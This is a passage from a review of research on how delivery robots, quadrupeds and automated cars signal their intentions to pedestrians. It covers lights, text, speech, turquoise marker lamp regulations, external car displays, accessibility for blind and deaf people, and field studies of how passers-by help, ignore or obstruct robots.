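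Learning could also explain part of the Munich result. Visitors saw each light without a demonstration, so the experiment compared an unfamiliar code with already familiar spoken language. Residents who pass the same delivery robot every day might understand its lights much better after a week. But tourists would still be new to them, and residents can learn a code only if all the robots in their street use the same one. People also need a clear view from a distance to follow a demonstration, which they rarely get on a crowded pavement.

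### Words on a four-legged robot

*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared more kinds of signal on a single robot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot. The 210 participants each watched ten video clips online in which the robot was about to turn, pass someone, start moving or meet a pedestrian at a crossing, and predicted what it would do next. Left and right turns were separate answers, which makes this a stricter test of turn signals than the one in Munich.

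People predicted correctly 88 per cent of the time with written text on the robot, 82 per cent with spoken words, 58 per cent with lights and 44 per cent with body movements such as leaning or crouching. With no signal, they were right only 14 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

As in Munich, words ranked above lights. The study also has some of the same weaknesses. The words again resembled the answers, and the researchers enlarged the display so that viewers could see it clearly. They acknowledge that videos may exaggerate how well text, sound and lights work. Schreiter and colleagues found a drop between screen and museum, so the 88 per cent is unlikely to hold on a real pavement, where the text may be too small to read or face the wrong way.

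Cohen and colleagues also asked people to rate their confidence. Those who saw no signal rated it at about 4.7 out of 7, although they were nearly always wrong. Those who saw the body movements were right three times as often but less confident, at about 4.2. Bystanders may therefore not realize that they don't know where a robot is going when it gives no signal, and people who feel sure of its path have little reason to keep their distance or look for a stop button.

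### What blind and deaf people would perceive

Schreiter and colleagues recommend using lights to show the robot's status and the gesturing, speaking figure to show its intentions. This is sensible for most people who can see and hear. But a blind person would not learn that the robot has a fault, which is when she most needs to keep away from it. A deaf person would see the figure point but miss its words. The researchers tested the figure without speech only in the blocked-path case, where 28 per cent of people read it as an error.

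None of the experiments above shows how well such signals work for blind or deaf people, and Baraka and Veloso excluded colour-blind people from their online test. The best evidence on blindness comes from interviews with 17 visually impaired people in *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022). Some participants with low vision could not see the small, dim indicator lights on their robots, and one had trouble telling the colours apart. She also said that a delivery robot she was waiting for outside her building arrived and stood there silently, and that she could see just enough to find it.

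Five of the 17 had trouble with their vacuum robots' buttons, which were flat and felt like the surrounding surface. A blind pedestrian could have the same problem with a stop button on a robot in a public space. A raised button in the same place on every robot would help, as long as she could find it without touching moving parts.

Sound can help people locate a robot. *Auditory Localization and Assessment of Consequential Robot Sounds* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which listeners judged where a robot was going as it moved behind a curtain. Adding an alert sound generally made them more accurate. But people may not realize that a beep comes from a robot. In *Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of a suitcase-shaped robot that guides blind people, one participant expected passers-by to mistake a beep for a smartphone and suggested that the robot say "AI suitcase is passing through".

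Speech also poses problems for blind listeners. "Turning left" and "the obstacle in front of me" are useful only to a listener who knows which way the robot is facing. "Moving towards the wall" or "stopping to let you pass" would be clearer. Listeners also have to know the language, which matters in a museum where only 41 per cent of the participants came from Germany.

For deaf people, the closest experimental evidence comes from research on automated cars. In *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface*, Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues (2026) had 32 people, half of them deaf or hard of hearing, cross a virtual road in front of an automated car. Visual signals led people to step into the road sooner. Speech did not, but it increased their trust and made them feel safer. A signal that makes people feel safe without helping them act has benefits but also risks, particularly if the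 vehicle has misjudged the situation.

Many people with hearing loss hear some sound, so speech can help some of them, but it is unreliable. *Exploring the Impacts of Background Noise on Auditory Stimuli of Audio-Visual eHMIs* (2026) found that loud traffic noise sometimes drowned out a car's sound signals completely. Some hearing technologies could also treat a bell as background noise and filter it out. The same could happen to a robot's chime on a busy street.

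A humanoid with hands could in principle use sign language. *Using the Pepper Robot to Support Sign Language Communication* (2025) explores this with a commercial robot and Italian Sign Language. It notes that robots that can sign are still rare and that written text is only a partial solution for deaf people. Sign languages also differ between countries, and a signing robot has to face the person it addresses.

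A better arrangement would give every safety message in at least two forms, one visible and one audible. An error could produce a red light, the word "fault" on a display and a short spoken warning when somebody approaches. Cohen and colleagues found that viewers were, on average, no more accurate with combined signals than with text or speech alone, so a company that tests only sighted and hearing people may see little reason to pay for both. But a blind or deaf person may be able to use only one of the two forms, so each needs to contain the whole message.

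## Lamps and displays on automated cars

Carmakers are closer to agreeing on a shared set of light signals than makers of delivery robots or humanoids. Regulators in the United States, China and at the United Nations (UN) are drafting rules for a turquoise lamp that shows when a car is driving itself. The lamp does not show whether the car will stop for somebody at the kerb. Engineers have designed external displays for that purpose but disagree about what the displays should show.

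### What the turquoise lamp means

The lamp comes from SAE International's J3134, *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025). SAE, an engineers' association, published the document in May 2019 and revised it in December 2025. It is a recommended practice, so carmakers don't have to follow it. Tech Briefs' *The Light That Tells You a Car Is Driving Itself* calls it the only global lighting standard for automated driving, which overstates its status because the UN is still drafting binding rules. SAE also defines the levels of driving automation. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes but the driver must watch the road. From Level 3, nobody has to watch the road while the system is on, although a Level 3 driver must take over when asked.

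Mercedes-Benz has fitted the lamps to cars with DRIVE PILOT, its Level 3 system. The company says they are in the headlights, the rear lights and the indicators on the door mirrors, and glow steadily while the system is driving. A police officer who sees someone watching a film at the wheel can tell from the lamps whether that is allowed.

People often look at a driver's face before they step into the road, but the person at the wheel of a Level 3 car may look up and smile without controlling whether the car brakes. A pedestrian who knows what the lamp means would not rely on that smile, but she still wouldn't know whether the car had detected her.

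The colour of a lamp that identifies an automated car has to differ from the colours already used on vehicles. Red means braking, amber means turning, headlights are white, and emergency vehicles flash blue or red. Infobae's *Carros autónomos podrían ser identificados por el color de su luz* (2026) reports that J3134 draws on studies in which people recognised an automated car more easily by a colour with no other use. Turquoise also did well in tests of its physiological and psychological effects, according to laSexta's *La razón por la cual las luces turquesas ya se ven*.

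The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS) considers it unlikely that the public broadly associates turquoise with automated driving. Mercedes-Benz expects turquoise lamps to help if the public first learns their meaning, according to SlashGear's *The NHTSA Wants Custom Lights To Identify Driverless Cars*. The robot's turn signal in the Texas corridor experiment showed how much it matters that people learn a signal's meaning first.

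### Where cars may carry the lamp

| Place | Position in 2026 | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Production cars may carry it | Mercedes EQS and S-Class with DRIVE PILOT, from model year 2026 |
| California | Test permit, announced in December 2023 | Freeways only |
| Germany | Test permit until July 2028 | Valid nationwide, for Mercedes |
| United States (federal) | Proposal of October 2026 | Optional, only for cars that can drive without anyone watching the road |
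| China | Draft mandatory standard of October 2026 | Optional from Level 3, banned on all other cars |
| UN vehicle rules | Draft regulation | Applies if a maker fits the lamp |

Mercedes-Benz's own announcement reports the American state permits, and Interia's *Turkusowe światła w autach. Co oznaczają nowe przepisy?* reports the German one. None of the six makes the lamp compulsory.

The federal proposal is the most detailed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets American vehicle safety standards, published it on 26 October 2026 and invited comments until 25 November. According to Tamindir's *Otonom Sürüşteki Otomobiller Camgöbeği Işık Yakabilecek* (2026), a car would have four to eight lamps, covering the front, both sides and the rear. They would have to turn off as soon as somebody in the car needed to watch the road. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights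 For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* reports that the lamps would have to be at least 15 inches (38 cm) above the ground and no brighter than the parking lights. NHTSA could not quantify the safety benefit.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026) summarises a UN technical draft from June 2026 that made front and rear lamps mandatory. By September, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft covered only cars whose makers choose to fit the lamps, and it included a tentative sentence that would let countries ban their use. A driver entering a country with such a ban might then have to switch the lamps off, although the June draft prohibited manual switching.

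GlobalAutoRegs' *TF AVSR* (2025) records that the chair of the UN's group of lighting experts and the experts from France and Japan wanted the lamps on automated cars to be visible from all sides to every road user, including pedestrians as well as the police.

If only half of all self-driving cars carry the optional turquoise lamp, a pedestrian who doesn't see one learns very little, because the car may still be driving itself. The lamp may also stay rare. Tamindir reports that Mercedes stopped the rollout of DRIVE PILOT in January 2026 and will offer a Level 2 system in the revised S-Class instead. Driverless taxi companies such as Waymo and Zoox could adopt the lamp, but the American proposal would not require them to.

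### Blue lights on cars that still need a driver

Showing the lamp on the wrong car does more harm than leaving it off the right one. Stanford CIS argues that nobody can rely on turquoise if any car shows it while no automated driving system is engaged. If 10,000 cars showed the lamp and 2,000 of them were only Level 2, a police officer who saw a driver asleep behind a turquoise light would have a one in five chance of looking at a car that nobody was supervising.

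Carmakers in China fitted "little blue lights" to Level 2 cars to show that the driver assistance was on. In July 2026, several of them learned that the lights would be banned, according to *官方定调 L2 级别智驾禁用“小蓝灯”*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The draft standard of 20 October bans the marker lamp on any car below Level 3 and reserves a blue-green colour for it. The proposed starting date is 1 January 2028, but models that already have approval would get up to four more years, IT之家 reports. People in Chinese cities may therefore see blue lights on Level 2 cars and blue-green lamps on cars at Level 3 or above for some time.

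### Taking advantage of a cautious car

A person who recognises a self-driving car can also exploit it. Maxim Vovenko made this objection in one of the roughly 30 comments NHTSA had received by 2 November, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*. He expects some drivers to cut in front of the car or brake sharply ahead of it, counting on it to avoid a collision. A pedestrian could step out in front of it for the same reason.

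This is plausible, but it applies to some cars much more than others. Most driverless taxis are easy to recognise by their sensors, and the San Francisco activists who immobilised them with traffic cones could identify them without a lamp. A lamp makes more difference on a Mercedes that otherwise looks like any other. DRIVE PILOT worked on motorways, where there are few pedestrians and a driver who cuts in too closely also puts himself at risk.

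NHTSA cites an international survey in which more than 80 per cent of drivers wanted a lamp to identify automated cars, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). The survey is good evidence of demand, but it does not show whether drivers would use the information to give these cars more room or to cut in front of them.

Researchers can answer that question on the road by running the same cars along the same routes with the lamp on and off, and counting how often other drivers cut in. If drivers normally cut in once per 100 km, and did so a fifth more often with the lamp on, researchers would need about 43,000 km in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the 95 per cent confidence level. Mercedes had five cars in California between 2023 and 2025 to study how other drivers reacted. Each car would have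 had to cover about 17,000 km across both conditions, which is feasible in two years. A study that measured only whether people notice the lamp would not answer Vovenko's objection.

### Displays for the person at the kerb

Researchers call a display on the outside of a car an external human-machine interface, or eHMI. Its purpose is to replace the nod or wave that a driver might give. The main designs are:

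| Design | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Walk" or "Braking" | People have to be close enough to read it and know the language |
| Symbol | Silhouette of a pedestrian | It may mean "I have detected you" or "cross now" |
| Light band | Slow cyan pulse while the car yields | People have to learn the code |
| Coloured strip | Green for "cross", red for "wait" | Green could also mean that the car is about to go |
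| Animated eyes | Eyes turn to the pedestrian when it is safe to cross | Two people standing together may both think the eyes are on them |

*Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (2026) tested a coloured strip and eyes on a car that either stopped or drove on. Pedestrians tend to ask for more literal signals. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), the features they considered most necessary included text, labels, silhouettes and a speedometer on the outside of the car.

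Infobae reports that carmakers and taxi companies have spent years testing their own text signs, sounds and lights to show that nobody is driving, and that no common standard has emerged. Learning one company's signals may therefore not help people understand another's.

Lighting rules may also prohibit some designs. China's draft would bar any lamp function from displaying text, except for illuminated logos. It is unclear whether this would apply to a separate screen. Driving Vision News' *Consolidated Resolution on the Common Specification of Light Source Categories (R.E.5)* (2025) describes a proposal to the UN's lighting experts that would expressly deny approval to cars with any light or light signal not listed in the main UN regulation on vehicle lighting. The carmakers' association OICA asked for exceptions.

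Another problem is that the light band is often the same colour as the marker lamp. *From Passersby to Placemaking* (2026) cites research in which an evenly pulsing cyan band on the front of a car worked well as a sign that the car was yielding. Under the proposed rules, a steady light of nearly the same colour means only that the car is driving itself. A pedestrian would have to tell the two signals apart by the pulse alone.

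NHTSA asked the public whether the marker lamp should be allowed to flash to tell pedestrians that the car is about to move. If flashing is allowed, a flashing cyan lamp could mean that one car is about to move, while a pulsing cyan band on another means that it is letting pedestrians pass. A September 2026 proposal to the UN group would avoid this conflict by requiring a steady lamp. It would be safer to keep cyan steady everywhere and use a different signal for yielding.

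### "Walk" or "Braking"

A display can describe what the car is doing ("Braking") or tell the pedestrian what to do ("Walk"). Pedestrians can act on an instruction more quickly, because a description leaves them to work out what it means for them. But "Braking" reports only the car's own action, while "Walk" also implies that other traffic will stop, and the car's sensors can't establish that a van in the next lane will brake too.

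Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, tested both kinds of display in virtual reality. Their 45 participants stood at a four-lane road with no traffic lights, and a headset recorded where they looked. The approaching cars either yielded or drove on. Some displayed "Walk" or "Stop", some displayed "Braking" or "Driving", and some had no display.

Both kinds of display made crossing more mentally demanding and drew people's eyes away from other traffic. The "Braking" and "Driving" displays were worse in this respect, as people looked at them for longer and looked more at cars in lanes that did not concern them.

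The instructions "Walk" and "Stop" caused the more dangerous mistake. When one car yielded and another did not, people misjudged the situation more often with instructions than with descriptions. They were usually misled by the signal from a car yielding in a different lane. The display was accurate about its own car, but people took it as permission to cross the road.

The participants were 20 to 28 years old, so the experiment can't show how a child or an elderly person would cope. Thirty-five of the 45 studied or worked in transport, so the group probably understood traffic better than most people. Participants also moved a virtual figure with a controller, and stepping in front of a car is easier when it takes little effort and carries no risk of injury.

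On this evidence, a car's display should describe the car's own movement. A moment's delay while a pedestrian reads "Braking" is much less serious than a step in front of the wrong car. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) chose a slow-pulsing light band partly because it shows that a car is yielding without looking like an instruction.

### Whether the car's movement is enough

Critics of displays argue that pedestrians can already decide when to cross by watching whether a vehicle is slowing down, how large the gap is and how soon the car will reach them. *Designing Drone Interfaces to Assist Pedestrians Crossing Non-Signalised Roads* (2026) lists all three among the cues for crossing. Explicit signals are seldom necessary even between people. Where movement alone makes the situation clear, a display may confuse the pedestrian, according to earlier research reviewed by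 Ye and colleagues.

Colley and colleagues accept most of this, but reply that movement is a poor guide at the moment the car begins to slow down, because the car may be yielding or only approaching with care.

A calculation shows how long the doubt can last. Two hypothetical cars approach at 50 km/h and begin to brake steadily when they are 40 m from a pedestrian. One will stop just before her, while the other will pass her at 30 km/h:

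| Time since braking began | Car that will stop | Car that will drive past |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50 km/h, 40 m away | 50 km/h, 40 m away |
| 1 s | 41 km/h, 27 m away | 44 km/h, 27 m away |
| 2 s | 33 km/h, 17 m away | 39 km/h, 15 m away |
| 3 s | 24 km/h, 9 m away | 33 km/h, 5 m away |

After one second, the cars are equally far away and their speeds differ by only 3 km/h, which hardly anyone could see from the kerb. The difference becomes plain after about three seconds. A cautious pedestrian waits the full 5.8 seconds it takes the first car to stop. A display that lights up when braking begins, rather than once the car has stopped, could save her several seconds.

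The car could also make its movement clearer by braking harder at first and stopping further from the pedestrian. Pedestrians don't have to learn a code or be able to read to understand this, though it helps blind pedestrians no more than a light does. It may also annoy passengers and drivers behind. Carmakers should try it before adding a screen.

### A band that was always right

Colley and colleagues tested their light band with 40 people in virtual reality. Each played a pedestrian, a cyclist and a driver, with and without the band, and with three levels of distraction. As drivers, they met two other cars at an unmarked crossroads, where German priority rules required each of the three cars to wait for another.

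With the band, people felt safer, trusted the automated cars more and found the situation less demanding, whichever of the three roles they played. One design could therefore serve all three groups, so cars would not need a separate display for each.

The published description is ambiguous about when the band blinks, because the main text has it blink when the car intends to yield, while a caption has it blink when the car fully stops. By the calculation above, only the earlier signal would help a pedestrian decide sooner.

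Colley and colleagues studied only situations in which the automated car yielded. This was a reasonable way to find out whether a band helps at the ambiguous moment. But trust in the display is only good if the display is reliable, and since the band was never wrong, the experiment can't show what people do when the band is wrong.

The 2025 study of pedestrians' wishes also found that a display led pedestrians to cross earlier and more confidently, much as visual signals did in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Crossing earlier saves time if the car yields, but if it doesn't, the pedestrian is in the road with less time to get out of the way.

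### When the display is wrong

Overtrust means relying on a signal more than it deserves. Researchers can measure it by having a display signal that the car is yielding while the car drives on, and counting how many people step out. They then have to subtract the number who step out in front of the same car with no display, since some pedestrians misjudge cars anyway. Ye and colleagues came close to such a test with their mixed signals, although no single display was false. They also cite Kaleefathullah and colleagues (2022) as evidence that overly prescriptive messages can prompt people to cross before it is safe.

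A false signal leaves a pedestrian little margin for error. Walking at 1.4 m/s, she needs 2.5 seconds to cross a lane 3.5 m wide. A car 40 m away, continuing at 50 km/h, arrives in 2.9 seconds. If she steps out as soon as the signal appears, she clears the lane 0.4 seconds before the car arrives. If she hesitates for one second and then trusts the display without looking at the car again, she is still in the lane when it arrives.

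Even rare false signals matter. If 1,000 taxis each yielded to pedestrians 100 times a day, and one display in 100,000 was wrong, there would be about one false signal a day across the fleet. Pedestrians used to correct signals would have learned not to check whether the car was stopping. Better reliability therefore reduces the number of false signals but makes each one more dangerous, so the display should depend on the brakes. If it can light up only while the car is slowing down, a software error alone can't make it signal a stop when the car isn't braking, though the car might still fail to stop completely.

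Studies on virtual roads are limited because people wearing a headset know that the car can't hit them. Researchers can get closer to real behaviour by hiding the driver of an ordinary car, so that it appears to drive itself through real traffic. Colley and colleagues, who value this method for its realism, mention a study in which people driving their own cars encountered a car with a hidden driver and an external display.

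Hidden-driver studies are a good way to find out whether strangers notice a display and whether they behave differently when it is off. They are unsuited to measuring overtrust, because it would be irresponsible to show a stranger a false "Walk" and then drive on. Experiments on failing displays therefore have to be run in a simulator or on a closed track, where people know they are taking part in a test.

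### Several people reading one signal

Most experiments put one pedestrian in front of one car. On a real street, everyone within sight of a display can read it, including people the car is not stopping for.

Suppose an automated car on a two-way street stops for a woman and displays "Walk". A man on the opposite pavement sees the word and steps off the kerb, but he first has to cross the other lane, where the traffic has not yielded to anyone. Participants in Ye and colleagues' study made this kind of mistake.

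Suppose instead that his lane is empty and he sets off four seconds after she does. He reaches the stopped car's lane after 6.5 seconds. By then she has been on the pavement for 1.5 seconds, so the car no longer needs to wait for her. Its sensors, not the word he read, determine whether it stays still. "Braking" would have been no better, because it doesn't indicate how long the car will wait.

In one of Colley and colleagues' scenarios, virtual pedestrians stood about 8 m from the participant. They made the street busier but did not cross, so the test covered distraction, not cases where two people each think a signal is meant for them. Animated eyes are meant to single out one person, but this gets harder as people stand closer together or the car gets further away. Projecting a message onto the road in front of one pedestrian might address her more precisely, at least at night and on a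 dry surface.

A simpler rule would protect a group better. The car would show that it is waiting as long as anybody is in its path or about to enter it, then switch to a clear warning for two or three seconds before it moves. The man would then not need to know whom the car had stopped for, though he would still have to look at the other lane.

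## How passers-by treated robots on real streets

The people who crossed virtual roads in front of automated cars knew they were in a test. On a real street, a pedestrian may notice a robot's signal, read it correctly and act on it, or she may decide to ignore the robot or test it. Each of these calls for a different remedy, though people often group them all as "reactions to robots". A louder beep, for example, only helps someone who has not noticed the robot.

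In two field studies, researchers secretly drove the robots. For *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), Yu, Wang and colleagues parked a white box on wheels in front of a leafy puddle on a university campus in Sydney, as if its software could not decide whether to go on. Two lenses on the box flipped open. Anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture of the obstacle and a request for help, and could answer aloud. For *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025), Bu, Fischer and Ju sent two rubbish bins on wheels around the café tables of Astor Place, a square in Manhattan, in autumn 2022.

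Other researchers followed robots that companies or cleaning staff were running:

- Alexander (2022), in *Robots Among Us*, reports what students saw during a trial of Kiwibot delivery robots in San José, California, in October 2021.
- Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, filmed delivery robots from the company Starship in two English towns and observed more of them in Tallinn, Estonia.
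- Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, walked alongside delivery robots in two districts of Seoul, more than a year after the service began.
- Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, filmed two floor-cleaning robots at a large European airport.

| Place | Who ran the robots | What the researchers collected |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Two hidden researchers | 15.5 hours of observation, 29 cases of people helping, 45 interviews |
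| New York | Two hidden research assistants | 10 hours of filming, 274 interactions, interviews with 65 individuals or groups |
| San José | Kiwibot | 12 hours of observation, 82 short surveys, 39 longer interviews |
| Milton Keynes and Northampton | Starship | About 12 hours of video |
| Seoul | Two robot companies | A week of notes and street interviews in each district |
| European airport | Cleaning staff | 6 hours of video |

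### Noticing the robot

Most people walked past Yu and colleagues' robot without noticing it, though the researchers had expected it to attract attention because no other mobile robots were in use on the Sydney campus or nearby. They added a waving flagpole, which made little difference, and later a two-note beep. The beep made more people look, including some absorbed in their phones, but not many more of them helped.

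The effect on how often people helped was small. At one location, people helped about 2.3 times an hour without the flag and 2.0 times with it. At a busier location, they helped 1.6 times an hour with the flag alone and 2.0 times when the robot also beeped. These differences come from a handful of cases and could easily be due to chance.

The researchers' estimates of foot traffic imply that around 13,000 people passed during the 15.5 hours, or about 450 for each time someone helped the robot. This ratio understates how helpful people were, because the robot spent some of that time driving back to its starting point and waiting there.

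People can also fail to notice a robot because they are in a hurry. About 650,000 commuters and visitors pass through the busier of the two Seoul districts every day. Most walked fast and looked straight ahead, often while on the phone. Few looked down at the robot, which was 72 cm tall, so people often swerved at the last moment or nearly collided with it. In the quieter district, office workers and residents sometimes stopped to watch it.

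In England, people rarely paid attention to the Starship robots, although each had a blinking orange flag. A video cannot show whether someone overlooked a robot or saw it and lost interest, so Yu and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had looked at the robot and walked on.

### Reading a robot that has stopped

Nine of those 21 people had not realised the robot needed help. Two thought the waving flag was a greeting, and three took the beep as a warning not to bump into the robot. Even among those who stopped to help, nine of the 12 who mentioned the flag or the beep said it had only caught their attention. Unlike the robot at Carnegie Mellon's lifts, this one had no request for help in plain view.

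A robot that stops without explanation is especially hard to interpret. In San José, the delivery robots stopped often and started again seemingly at random. People stopped too, looked at the face on the robot's front screen for a second, and then stepped tentatively round it or went another way.

People cannot tell whether a stationary robot is letting them pass or is stuck, which Brown and colleagues call the "halting problem". In one of their clips, a cleaning robot stops in the path of a couple and of a mother with her child. Both pairs wait a few seconds, then start to walk round it, just as the robot sets off into the path of the mother and child. She has to pull the child along, almost running, to get past.

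In another clip, the robot heads for a gap in a café queue. The customers move apart to let it through, but it stays where it is, turning its steering wheel from side to side, and then goes round the queue. The researchers chose clips like these to illustrate problems, so the clips do not show how often they occur. Much of the time, the robots moved around the airport without trouble.

Robots can also mislead people without sending deliberate signals, because people read meaning into ordinary movements and delays. In New York, people asked the robot bins whether they wanted rubbish and took a wobble caused by bumpy ground as a "yes". One girl thought a bin had rejected her rubbish when a technical problem had delayed its response. Another girl saw one bin bump the other to free it and asked whether they were fighting.

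### A product, an art project or a public service

Bu and colleagues' main finding is that people wanted to know what the robot bins were doing in the square. Some thought they might be an art project, a joke or a test of public opinion. People looked around for whoever was in charge, and asked strangers and the interviewer who owned the robots. Few asked how the robots worked. Fourteen people raised privacy concerns about the cameras, such as whether the footage was stored.

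According to Bu and colleagues, people need to know what a deployment is for before they can decide how to behave. A woman who liked the idea of cleaner tables put her rubbish in the bin and showed a newcomer how to use it. A French couple who thought the bins were a prank played along. Someone who suspects surveillance may avoid the robot or attack it.

This is plausible, but the study cannot show how much the answer would change people's behaviour. The researchers deliberately left out signs, so they had no labelled robots for comparison. People who disliked the bins also tended to leave or refuse an interview. A better test would label the same bins as a city recycling service on some days and an art project on others, and count how many people used, avoided or blocked them.

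The researchers recommend signs or symbols that show what the robot is for, who owns it, how to treat it and what happens to the video. An American contact plate shows only who owns the robot.

Showing the control mode does not explain a robot's purpose. *Sharing the Sidewalk* (Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of a 2021 Kiwibot trial in Pittsburgh. The robot's front screen showed "Autonomous", "Help" or "Thank You" at specific times, but people who knew little about the robots still made up stories about what they did and what they were for. *Piloting Sidewalk Delivery Robots in Pittsburgh, Miami-Dade County, Detroit, and San Jose* (Howell, Steckler and Larco) describes how Pittsburgh and San José tested the same company's robots in one programme, so some of the confusion in both cities may be specific to that robot.

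### Giving way

Passers-by most often got out of the robot's way. In both Seoul districts, people consistently gave way, and the robots rarely moved aside for them. When a person blocked the path, the robot sounded a car horn or played a recorded voice saying, "Hello, I'm delivering. Let me pass by." It did neither when the obstacle was a box, a banner, a dog or another delivery robot. In Japan, such a horn could prompt the police to intervene.

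In San José, too, people moved around robots far more often than robots moved around people. Weinberg and colleagues describe an earlier study on an Arizona campus in which pedestrians and cyclists changed course to avoid collisions, and cyclists had slightly more problems. In West Hollywood, Marohn recorded whether pedestrians veered, stopped or changed speed near delivery robots, but considers the study's 25 observations too few for firm conclusions.

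People can give way to a robot without understanding it. The mother at the airport got past the robot without knowing what it would do next. A company that counts encounters without a collision may therefore conclude that its signals work when people are avoiding collisions by being careful.

### Helping a robot unasked

People often helped robots that had visibly failed. During nine hours of observation in San José, robots got stuck nine times and tipped over three times, and bystanders set them going again every time. In England, a passer-by interrupted her journey to press the button at a pedestrian crossing for a Starship robot. Weinberg and colleagues also cite a study in Estonia in which pedestrians freed delivery robots from heavy snow.

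San José's perfect record is compatible with the low rate in Sydney because the two figures measure different things. Alexander counts incidents that ended with somebody helping, while the Sydney figure compares cases of help with everyone who walked past. Even in Sydney, somebody helped about every 32 minutes. A robot lying on its side also needs no signal to show what is wrong, unlike one standing in front of a puddle.

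Of the 29 people or groups who helped in Sydney, 23 told the robot it could go on, four cleared the path and two pushed it. Some people joined in because others had. One group was about to leave when another arrived, and the two groups talked and then approached the robot together.

These spoken answers worked as an override because a hidden researcher drove the robot on after somebody told it to go. If software obeyed any stranger, a prankster could send a robot into traffic. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that bystanders' help may be unreliable and that a robot would need safeguards against it.

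The hidden researchers also make the results on trust hard to interpret. Ten people said they trusted the robot more after the encounter, and only one said they trusted it less. Some thought it was intelligent enough to recognise its own uncertainty, or that their answers would train it, but a person with a gamepad was moving it. People might trust an autonomous robot less if it ignored their answer or asked the same question the next day.

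Helping a robot can also be dangerous. In San José, construction workers freed a robot tangled in wires on an active building site. They probably knew the site's hazards, but Alexander worries that members of the public might take similar risks to rescue a robot from tram tracks. A company should therefore make it easy to report a stuck robot, and a robot in a dangerous place should not ask passers-by to come and help.

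### Ignoring, teasing and damaging robots

Nine of the 21 people interviewed after walking past the Sydney robot understood that it was in difficulty. Five of them left it alone because it was somebody else's property, and one said touching it would be rude. Three felt unqualified to help. They already understood the situation, so they needed permission to act rather than a clearer signal.

A passer-by who recognises a danger may still hesitate to press a robot's stop button because the machine is expensive and belongs to a company. A label such as "Anyone may press this in an emergency" would make clear that passers-by are allowed to use the button, and when.

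People in Seoul were much less hesitant. They touched the robots and fiddled with their antennas, and in the quieter district some opened the food compartments of robots parked outside restaurants. They may have grown used to the robots, which had been there for more than a year. People can also explore a parked robot out of curiosity, without having to solve a problem.

Most of the obstruction in San José was similarly mild. People most often reacted by taking pictures, and next most often by interfering with the robot, on purpose or by accident. Some blocked it while taking a photograph, others stepped in front of it out of curiosity, and a few did so repeatedly.

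Three of the 12 hours of observation took place in a crowded shopping mall, where the visitors included families with small children. The students made almost 40 per cent of their observations there, about twice as many per hour as downtown. The general pattern was the same in both places. The published account does not separate children from adults, so it cannot show whether children blocked the robots more often.

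In England, a group of young children blocked a Starship robot while they excitedly inspected it. Brown and colleagues mention early observations of children who discovered that they could play with a robot's sensors. This play is appealing because a robot with a protective stop halts every time somebody steps in front of it. Some adults in New York similarly blocked a robot bin's camera to see what it would do.

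Rougher treatment was less common. A pedestrian in Northampton grabbed and pulled a Starship robot's antenna. In San José, nobody threw anything at the robots or vandalised them. Streetsblog SF (2022) quotes Nico Larco, a researcher on the wider Kiwibot programme, as saying that the trials had met with more curiosity than conflict. He warned that this could change with many more robots or in denser areas. The later petition against delivery robots in Chicago suggests that his caution was justified.

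In the most serious attack in these studies, a man in New York followed one of the bins, pointed at it and repeatedly asked passers-by who was responsible for it. After one of them said she loved the robots, he pulled the bin over and walked away. Bu and colleagues assume he associated it with surveillance, but the motor drowned out most of what he said, so he may have had other reasons. A sign naming the university might have answered his question or given him a clearer target.

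### Who pays when pedestrians give way

Stepping aside for a robot delays most people very little. If it delays 200 people an hour by two seconds each, they lose less than seven minutes in total. But if it blocks a dropped kerb, a wheelchair user may have to go 100 m to the next one and 100 m back. At 1 m/s, she loses 200 seconds, as much time as 100 of the people who walked round the robot lost between them.

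She may also meet robots more often than an average pedestrian. According to *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), field studies suggest that delivery robots and people with mobility disabilities have similar difficulties on pavements, and that the robots may become obstacles themselves. Both need a smooth surface and a dropped kerb. When the rest of the pavement is cracked or cluttered, they have to use the same narrow strip.

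Access for disabled people was the main safety concern in the San José interviews, which included people with different abilities. Interviewees were worried about what could happen, some of them on behalf of others, but none mentioned seeing or hearing of a robot that blocked a pavement. In New York, people thought robots might help or hinder wheelchair users. Weinberg and colleagues also heard about possible access problems in Pittsburgh, where the robots mostly used wider or quieter pavements.

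Blind pedestrians can step aside only if they know where the robot is. The recorded voice in Seoul tells them that a robot is waiting, but not which way to move. Cheon and Shin also observed that tactile paving, the raised surface that blind people follow with a cane, noticeably affected how the robots moved. A robot that gets stuck there blocks the route that a blind person relies on.

Giving way to a robot is harder to justify when nobody benefits from the delivery. In Pittsburgh, Kiwibot completed only nine deliveries that residents had ordered. It also ran 1,400 simulated deliveries with empty robots to create more encounters with pedestrians. Passers-by could not tell which robots were empty, and nearly everyone who stepped aside was making room for one that was.

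People who free stuck robots are also doing work that the company would otherwise have to pay for. Weinberg and colleagues report that some social media users in Estonia called this free labour for the delivery companies. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) argues for studying the collective human work that keeps delivery robots running. A business should not depend every day on ordinary kindnesses such as pressing a crossing button for a robot.

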